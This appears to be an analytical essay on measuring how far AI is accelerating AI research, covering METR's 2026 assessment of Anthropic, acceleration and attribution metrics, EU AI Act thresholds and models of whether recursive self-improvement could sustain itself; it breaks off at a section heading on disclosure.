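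Advances in efficiency are a good place to look for evidence. Suppose Anthropic says that Claude helped to find a way to train models with less computing power. The company should be able to tell from its records whether Claude proposed the method, tested it or only wrote the code. Engineers can then train two small models, one with the method and one without, to measure the saving. To test for recursion, the company could give an older and a newer Claude the same set of research problems, with equal budgets and equal help from people. If the newer one produces more savings that hold up in independent checks, the improved model is contributing more to the next round. Repeating this over several models would be better, since one pair might differ by chance.

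The measure of success should not depend on how much anyone used AI. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* notes that the most commonly discussed metrics are about AI augmenting and replacing researchers. It proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that developers kept out of its training. Using more agents does not by itself lower a model's perplexity. If perplexity does fall, an assessor would also need the research records to tell whether better ideas or more chips lowered it.

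### Thresholds that rest on reach

Some rules deliberately use the number of users. Annex XIII of the European Union's AI Act lists the criteria the European Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. They include the model's size, the computation used to train it, its abilities and its number of registered end-users. Another criterion is the model's impact on the EU's internal market, which the Commission presumes is high once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. A registered firm that seldom logs in counts as much toward this threshold as one that relies on the model every day.

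The number of businesses using a model is a reasonable measure of how far the harm could spread if the model is faulty. A model that gives bad legal advice can do more damage at 10,000 firms than at ten, whether or not it helped to train any model. But gaining business users does not change a model's weights, so the number of users is not evidence of recursive self-improvement.

A count of customers also leaves out unreleased models. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing it, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules triggered by public deployment do not cover the risks of automated research during that time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi comments on METR's assessment of Anthropic that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos, but he thinks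 that reading no longer holds when unreleased models are included.

The AI Act has another test that does not depend on customers. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer might therefore use a model to build its successor for months before the test based on the number of business users could apply.

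Regulators could measure AI use inside the company instead. Outside evaluators might inspect a developer once AI led 20% of its research, a level Anthropic passed between February and August 2026. Usage is a suitable trigger for inspections because companies can measure it early and an unnecessary inspection does little harm. It would be a poor trigger for a pause because it does not show whether the models are improving faster, and a company close to the limit could stay below it by recording AI-led work as collaboration.

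## Measuring the speed-up and how much of it AI caused

A threshold based on speed instead of use requires two measurements of the models' own progress. The acceleration factor is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, the baseline. Attribution is the part of the extra speed that would disappear if the developer's researchers had to work without AI. A company could double its pace with no help from AI, for example by buying chips faster. AI could also be contributing a great deal at a company whose factor is 1, if good ideas are getting harder to find and AI only makes up for that.

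### How the yardstick and the baseline change the factor

The figures below are invented. For each October, they give the capability index score of a company's best model and the length of the tasks it can usually complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 100 | 108 | 120 | 140 |
| Task length | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |

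The acceleration factor for the last year depends on what the company counts and which earlier period it chooses:

| Yardstick | Against 2023–24 | Against 2024–25 | Against the average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points gained | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Hours of task length gained | 16 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Doublings of task length | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the threshold is 2 and progress is measured in index points, the company has crossed the threshold against the first baseline but not against the second. Hours are the most misleading measure. Task length quadruples every year, so its growth rate is constant, but the hours gained rise from three in one year to twelve in the next. Steady exponential growth measured in absolute amounts appears to accelerate every year.

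Real measurements have the same problem. METR measures models by the length of task they complete half the time, and first found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) found a doubling every 131 days counting from 2023 and every 89 days counting from 2024, so starting one year later makes growth look about 1.5 times as fast. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks are included, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

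Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in all but one, which came from a benchmark called WeirdML. For the other three, the best fit had separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. The cause of the acceleration is hard to isolate because, in the same few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power for running models.

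The combined revenue of several companies can grow at an increasing rate even when each company's growth rate is constant. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. A study of a single developer avoids this problem.

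### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is such a study. It ran from 12 August to 29 October. Four researchers carried it out, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic gave them internal benchmark scores and data on training, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. They also saw staff surveys and documents about work AI had done by itself, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of data it considered too sensitive.

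The benchmark scores included those of three unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that they were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

METR's main yardstick was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary by hugobowne, explains that the index uses item response theory, a method that estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. In the simplest form of the theory, a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

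1 / (1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One more point of ability raises this to 73%, two to 88% and three to 95%. Equal gains in ability therefore produce ever smaller gains on a benchmark that models have nearly solved, and the index corrects for that. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To detect an acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then compares the slopes.

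Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier estimate, in the technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the newer models in METR's data, so a few models were enough to change the estimate noticeably.

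A confidence interval of this kind accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. METR's overall judgement, which has a wider range, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Most of the project's staff came to hold this view, though some disagreement remained. Zvi points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

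Accounts of the result use different baselines. METR's overall judgement starts from March 2024. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a passage that compares the past year with the two years from October 2023. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, describes the baseline as the previous twelve months in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). These comparisons give the same factor only if earlier progress was steady. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate were 20% higher, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

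METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. It saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

AI produced this speed-up mostly by assisting people. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were not the main source, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A speed-up of this size could therefore occur at a company where people still direct every important stage of training. It is still relevant to safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*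 (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

### How much of the speed-up METR attributes to AI

In its summary, METR attributes "a majority" of the present acceleration to AI, but says this is uncertain and that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Infobae and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* both give METR's estimate as about 80%, which the latter calls a best guess. Cotra writes of "the large majority". These accounts are consistent if METR's best guess is 80% and it is more confident that the share is over half. The weaker claim is safer to use because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the number.

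The percentage is a share of the acceleration, not of total progress. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI's added help contributes 0.8 of the old pace, or 40% of current progress. Without that help, the company would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the pace without it would be 1.5 times the old one. These figures leave out any help researchers already got from AI during the baseline period. They also depend on the speed-up factor, which is uncertain. An 80% share of the acceleration would be 0.24 of the old pace if the factor were 1.3, and 1.6 times the old pace if it were 3.

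METR is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more of it, but compute could explain faster progress only if it had started to grow faster. If training compute triples every year, both in the baseline period and afterwards, it contributes to progress at the same rate throughout.

80,000 Hours reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. This is a good argument about one-time causes. A new training method that saves a third of the computing power raises the next model's score, and then progress returns to its old rate. But hiring can continue for years. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in about two years, and if researchers were joining faster than in the baseline period, that could have sustained some of the acceleration.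 Cotra assumes that the human workforce grew at roughly its old rate. METR could check this assumption because it had the staff numbers.

### The inference-compute objection

Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, objects that inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model, matters as well as training compute. Claude uses inference compute when it writes code, designs an experiment, generates training data or analyses results. Every leading developer has expanded its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. Ball concludes that the process is still limited by how much money the company can put into it.

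He also mentions two other sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity. He reports that such sceptics say the study lacks rigour and that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. The comparison with spending is weak evidence by itself. An index like AECI normally rises by a fixed amount each time developers multiply their computing power by a given factor, so spending would outgrow the score even in a period of steady progress. The relevant question is whether spending began to grow faster.

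Ball's own objection is stronger, but it does not show that METR was wrong to credit AI. The chips that run Claude speed up research only because Claude does useful work on them. The objection does raise the question of whether the help came from better models or from more copies of them. Suppose a company could measure its pace under four conditions, with its old pace as 1:

| | Old inference budget | New inference budget |
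|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| New model | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Together, the new model and the new inference budget add 0.9. If the company raises the budget first, the new model then adds 0.6, or two-thirds of the gain. If it introduces the model first, the model adds only 0.4, or 44%. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the model and the budget make each other more useful. Anyone who claims that AI caused 80% of a speed-up therefore needs to specify whether they are comparing the company with one that has no AI or with one that has the new model but the old inference budget.

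For a threshold, comparing progress with what would have happened without AI is enough to show that AI caused the speed-up. Showing recursion also requires evidence that the improved model itself contributes more. METR could have examined this difference using its data on Anthropic's spending on agents. But the finding it published with confidence covers only training compute, so Ball's objection remains unresolved.

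### Objections about the tasks and the evidence

AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and developers train models heavily on these tasks. Progress on them could double while progress in choosing research questions stays the same. METR accepts this and is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to broader work.

A study listed in METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the recent AI-written fixes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark of real software faults. The scores therefore overstate how useful the agents are, but they don't necessarily overstate the acceleration. If maintainers would reject half of the passing fixes every year, a doubling in passing fixes is still a doubling in useful ones. The measured acceleration would be too high only if the rejected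 share were growing. An assessor can check this by having maintainers review fixes from older and newer models without knowing which is which.

Good tests are getting harder to find. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in late November, covers publicly available models. One alternative is to count discoveries. METR has examined public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security for signs that language models have sped them up. Another is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR has classified the contributions that people and agents made to it. Such contests let outsiders see who proposed each improvement, but they are much smaller than a company's research.

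Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence in METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages, because Anthropic redacted it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the argument. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them for safety as well as competitive reasons, because faster progress elsewhere would add to the risks that worry METR.

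The redactions leave much less public support for attribution than for the acceleration factor. METR published the factor, its interval and the kind of index behind it, so outsiders can at least criticise the method. The public case for attribution consists mainly of the finding about training compute, the interviews and surveys, and METR's assurance that the missing evidence supports its view.

Mother Jones reports that critics also question METR's independence, because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. Anthropic has reasons to prefer either a high or a low speed-up factor. It was preparing to sell shares, and rapid progress might attract investors, but a high factor also brings demands for safeguards and a slowdown. Six METR employees have had broader access since October. According to CNA's *Anthropic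 grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they may publish assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. These terms are better than those for the November study, but they will help outsiders less if Anthropic can redact the causes of the speed-up as details of architecture.

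### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported an average gain of about 12 times. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

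People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed that it had made them faster. This result is a poor guide to the much better tools of 2026. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150), but developers expected so much help from AI that the study systematically missed tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR therefore thinks its newer estimate is probably too low. The 2025 trial is still good evidence that people's sincere estimates of their own productivity can be badly wrong.

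In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing and coarseness of the questions, and noted that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

In a May survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers answered separate questions about speed and value. Speed meant how much less time their tasks took, and value meant what they, their team or its leadership would find worthwhile. They estimated the gain in value at 1.6 to 2.1 times.

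Gains in speed and gains in value can differ greatly for the same day's work. Suppose a researcher used to spend eight hours on one analysis worth 10 points to her team. With AI, she finishes it in four hours and spends the other four making eleven charts. Each chart would have taken her eight hours by hand and is worth half a point. Without AI, the day's output would have taken 96 hours, so she can truthfully report a twelvefold gain in speed. But the value of her day rose only from 10 to 15.5 points, a factor of 1.55. As with Claude's 800 fixes, nobody would have made the charts by hand. Speed can also understate the benefit if AI makes it possible to do valuable work that nobody could have done before.

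Records of output avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day. Thomas Kwa argues in *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must therefore make individual researchers more than twice as productive. In a simple model of this kind, a researcher's output grows by a factor of 8 raised to the power of coding's share of the work, so it doubles if coding is a third of the work and grows 2.8-fold if coding is half. Unlike the share-of-work formula, such a model allows for people moving to projects that need more code.

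The estimate is only as reliable as the figure for code, which Anthropic itself does not take at face value. If the useful increase were fourfold, the two results would fall to 1.6 and 2. METR has also tried to put an upper limit on productivity gains using records of Claude Code sessions, a method that does not rely on people remembering how long a task used to take.

Cotra reasons in the other direction, from METR's factor to the help that each researcher must be getting:

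1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each supplied half of the old pace and training compute keeps growing as before, better methods must now supply 1.5 of a total pace of 2. That is three times their old contribution. Cotra allows for two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally, so that quadrupling labour alone only doubles the output. Two to three times the output then requires four to nine times the labour.
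3. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so sustaining it takes more labour as time goes on. She suggests that the gain needed today may be about tenfold, with a great deal of uncertainty.

Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 in the polls. But the second step depends heavily on the assumption that labour counts for half the work of finding methods. If it counted for two-thirds, the same calculation would require a gain of only 2.8 to 5.2. The polls and METR's factor can therefore both be right, but their agreement adds little support to either. METR is also cautious, saying only that its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

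### The order in which to rule out other causes

An assessor should begin with errors of measurement, because these could make the speed-up disappear, and leave the most expensive comparisons until last:

1. Test the old and new models on the same tasks with the same budget per task. A model that gets more attempts, or more time to reason, can score higher without being better. Then recalculate the factor with another baseline and at least one other yardstick.
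2. Date each model by the end of its training. If a company cuts the wait between training and release from six months to two, its releases will seem to speed up for a while, although its research has not.
3. Look for a single jump. If an index normally rises by 10 points a year and gains an extra 8 when the company first trains a much larger model, the factor for that year is 1.8. Scores for later models will show whether the faster rate continued.
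4. Compare the growth of training compute, experiment compute, research staff and data with their growth in the baseline period. An input that grows at its old rate cannot explain the acceleration by itself.
5. Trace the most important improvements to their origin. Some may have come from published research or from employees who joined from a competitor.
6. Separate better models from larger inference budgets by running both the old and the new model on both budgets.
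7. Measure AI's contribution directly. The company could assign similar research projects at random to teams with the newest model and teams with an older one, then compare the improvements that hold up in independent tests. Teams may refuse to work with no AI at all, as METR's experience with developers suggests, so an older model is a more realistic control.

The last comparison is expensive, and a company competing with others will not want to give some of its researchers a worse model. But an assessor who skips it and attributes to AI any speed-up the other steps don't explain will also attribute to AI the effects of every cause nobody thought to check.

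## Testing whether the improvement sustains itself

A company that has doubled its speed of progress may stay at the new speed, slow down again or keep getting faster. METR's acceleration factor can't distinguish these cases because it only compares one period with another. If Anthropic's researchers received a better model once and worked twice as fast from then on, the company would have a factor of 2 but no continuing acceleration. Progress keeps accelerating only if faster research produces models that speed up research again, by enough to make up for the easy discoveries running out.

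Requiring the improvement to sustain itself is a stricter test than the definition of RSI, which requires only that the improved AI contribute more to the next round. A model might do twice as much research as its predecessor and still take longer to find the next improvement, if that improvement requires three times as much work. The process would be recursive, but it would slow down without extra staff or chips.

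### When gains outrun diminishing returns

The simplest version of the condition comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They consider a case in which AI does all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. By software they mean everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, either because each AI system doing the research needs half the computing power or because the systems have become capable enough to have the same effect.

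The condition depends on one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research work done so far doubles. If further improvements get much harder to find, *r* is low. The time between doublings follows in four steps:

1. For software to double once, the total work has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before.
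3. After each doubling, the AI researchers on the same chips work twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days:

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | 2.69 times | 2 times | 1.74 times |
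| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.35 times | the same | 0.87 times |
| Days for the first five doublings | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 30 each | 30, 26, 23, 20, 17 |

Improvements get harder to find in every column. When *r* is 1.25, the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them would total only 232 days. No real system could follow the formula that far, because software must eventually approach a physical limit. When *r* is 0.7, software still improves 32-fold in about ten months before the slowdown becomes severe. Forethought thinks this gain might be similar to a year of present progress from software and hardware combined, but it would start from AI that could already do all AI research, so a process that fails the test can still be dangerous for a while.

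### What the simple model leaves out

The formula assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done, but some of them would duplicate each other's work. If doubling their number raised the pace of discovery by only 41%, the boundary would stay at *r* = 1, but progress would accelerate less above it and slow less below it. Each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the last at *r* = 1.25, and 1.16 times as long at *r* = 0.7. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes this loss in a fuller model, along with the size of the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software, which determine how far an acceleration could go.

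The formula also doesn't include a minimum time for a gain to feed back into the research. At *r* = 1.25, software is doubling every 17 days by the fifth doubling, but if a new model takes two months to train, researchers cannot benefit from every doubling as it happens. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this generation time as very important but neglected. It concludes that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity in a finite time, so the process could still be fast without reaching that extreme.

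Leaving out hardware makes the model less likely to predict accelerating progress. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that software is only one of many parts of AI development that could form feedback loops. If better AI also led to better or more plentiful chips, progress could accelerate even with *r* somewhat below 1.

Full automation is the most restrictive assumption for anyone judging a company today. When people still do part of the research, doubling the quality of the software does not double the research effort, so an assessor needs a condition that also works for research done by both people and AI.

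### A reproduction number for AI research

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences derives such a condition in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. His recursive reproduction number plays the same part as *k* in Fermi's pile. It is

*R* = χ*a* / σ

The three terms are:

- *a*, the recursive gain, is how strongly an increase in AI capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
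- χ, the operational closure, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches a successor. It lies between 0 and 1.
- σ, the frontier hardening, is how quickly research productivity falls as capability rises because the remaining improvements are harder.

A small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if *R* is above 1, and its effect fades if *R* is below 1. Closure is different from autonomy. A company where people review everything quickly and well can have a high χ, while a fully autonomous system whose proposals keep failing their tests has a low one.

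In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *a* stays at 3 while capability moves along a scale on which 1 is the limit of present methods:

| Capability | χ | σ | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.74 |

The loop first strengthens because more of each gain gets through, then weakens because the remaining improvements are harder. A scientific breakthrough could restart it. If a new method raised the limit from 1 to 1.5 when capability was 0.5, σ would fall to 2 and *R* would rise to 1.49. These values are illustrative and weren't measured at any company, so they show what could happen but can't be used to predict when.

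In this model, speed is also an unreliable sign of self-amplification. A bigger budget makes research faster, but in the basic model it does not change *R*, because the company also reaches harder problems sooner. A loop whose *R* has just passed 1 may also be hard to notice. An extra gain can grow by a factor of at most *R* over one development cycle. If *R* is 1.06 and a cycle takes six months, the gain grows by at most 6% in that time, which would easily disappear in the noise of benchmark scores.

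Feedback can speed up progress considerably even when *R* never reaches 1. In Burtsev's weakest scenario, *R* stays below 1 throughout, yet feedback shortens the time to what he labels artificial general intelligence from 24 years to about 21, and the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74.

A group of companies can amplify improvements together even if none of them could alone. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 from an equal improvement at the other, through published research, shared software or employees who change jobs. If both make one unit of improvement, each gets 0.7 from its own and 0.4 from its competitor's, for a total of 1.1, so the next round is larger than the last. With more companies and unequal exchanges, the same calculation uses a matrix of all the transfers, and the group is self-amplifying if the matrix's largest growth factor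 (its spectral radius) is above 1. Burtsev proves this for the case without delays.

A threshold applied to each company separately would miss this. The result also somewhat supports Anthropic's argument that publishing its methods could speed up progress elsewhere, but a regulator would still need to see how much companies learn from each other.

### An estimate for current models

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach a closely related condition and try to put real numbers into it. They avoid the disputed term RSI and ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if staff, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. It occurs when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

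- The return to research is how much better algorithms get for a given increase in research effort.
- The response of research to capability is how much a more capable model adds to that effort.
- The response of capability to algorithms is how much more capable models become when training needs less computing power.

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research is essentially Forethought's *r*. In Forethought's fully automated case, doubling the quality of the software doubles the research effort by definition, so the other two terms multiply to 1 and only *r* remains.

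Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year, meaning that training to a given ability takes about a third of the computing power it took a year earlier. Research effort has also grown about threefold a year, judging by staff numbers and chips. The return is therefore about 1.

Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the public index on which Anthropic's AECI is based. A tenfold increase in computing power or algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 15 points, which is a response of 6.5 in the formula's units. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its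 whole research operation about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured this response directly. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With this estimate, the product of the three terms is 0.56. If staff, chips and budgets stopped growing, and nothing were lost by doing work in parallel, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.35 times as long as the one before, much as in the column for *r* = 0.7.

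Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be strengthening. The 9% is an average since February 2025, when there was little evidence that AI made engineers faster, so it may understate what the latest models add. If the first eight points raised productivity only 1.3-fold and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent rate would be 14% a point, just below the threshold. As further evidence that feedback is strengthening, Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, although that figure measures only use.

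The verdict is also sensitive to the growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold a year. They also warn that the spread of coding agents has probably made research effort grow faster than their figure. Changing one rate at a time gives these thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
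|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold (an invented figure) | 0.7 | 23% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration very loose and a first draft in their note *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which has the same title as the paper they co-wrote. As of late November 2026, METR's list of research notes showed no later note on the paper. The calculation is good evidence about which quantities matter but weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold.

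Even if the condition is met, progress might accelerate in only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from broader, economically useful abilities. Models might get better and better at work whose results a program can check, which is all the loop needs, while improving slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, though a discovery made this way could later help with broader abilities too.

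### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

The technology writer Ramez Naam claims that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only 1.8. Their model can give factors as large as Naam's under less generous assumptions. If the true gain for researchers is 1.6-fold, as Greenblatt estimated, it comes to 2.9% a point, and the loop would have to be about 5 times stronger. If researchers' labour also accounts for only half of research effort, and experiments for the rest, the factor is about 10.

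Naam's estimate is therefore plausible for the average effect of AI so far. It does not show that the threshold is a long time away, because the strength of the loop can change with each model. If AI's effect on all research starts at 1.6, it would have to rise to about 7.5 over the next ten points of the index to average 15% a point. That would be an enormous change, but an assessor could watch for it. The polls in which Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain are too weak to establish such a change.

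### Whether chips and experiments would stop it

AI systems that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. If a company runs ten times as many of these systems on a fixed supply of chips, each has at most a tenth as much computing power for testing ideas. This could be a serious limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to work other than final training runs.

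Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This argument holds if small experiments reliably predict what will happen in large models, but some evidence suggests they often don't. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for pre-training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, which suggests that some improvements help only those with a great deal of computing power.

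In an extreme case, this dependence could stop the loop. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms and *T* the training compute, and suppose capability equals *T* multiplied by whichever of *A* and *T* is smaller. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing until the company buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because computing power kept growing and they had little reason to look for others. AI researchers with fixed hardware would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that improve capability without more compute.

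Training time could also limit the loop. Forethought answers that a company can use part of each gain in efficiency to train faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company could finish a run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making a better model. However, other work, such as safety testing, might not get faster.

A different objection is that AI speeds up only some parts of the research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest goes quickly at first and then stops. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Progress would then accelerate only temporarily. A better model may reach higher branches, though, so an assessor should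 check whether improvements resume with each new model and whether they come from parts of the work where earlier models had stopped finding any.

Whitfill and Cunningham find none of the evidence for these bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their position is reasonable, but it rests more on a lack of measurements than on evidence that the bottlenecks are weak.

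### How little is known about *r*

Forethought's case that *r* is above 1 relies mostly on estimates from other kinds of software. For image recognition, Epoch AI's median estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Each doubling would take 1.19 times as long as the last at the low end of that range and 0.67 times as long at the high end, so the range includes both a slowdown and an explosion. Epoch AI's central estimates elsewhere ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. All these estimates use the number of researchers as a measure of research effort. The image-recognition estimate is also based on the compute used to train a system, while the model of the loop is based on the compute used to run one.

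Forethought accepts these weaknesses but replies that preliminary work by Epoch AI put *r* for language models at least as high as for image recognition. It adds that the estimates count only gains in efficiency, so including new abilities would raise *r*. Both points favour a value above 1, but they do not make up for the lack of direct evidence. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill accept the basic formula in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* but see problems in applying it.

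Whitfill also helped try to estimate from past prices how well companies can replace experiments with labour, but the results were inconclusive. A company could learn more by randomly assigning different amounts of labour and computing power to comparable teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. If managers expected 20% more progress from doubling the researchers, 30% more from doubling the computing power and 100% more from doubling both, neither could easily replace the other, and AI labour alone would soon hit a limit.

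### What a company would have to disclose

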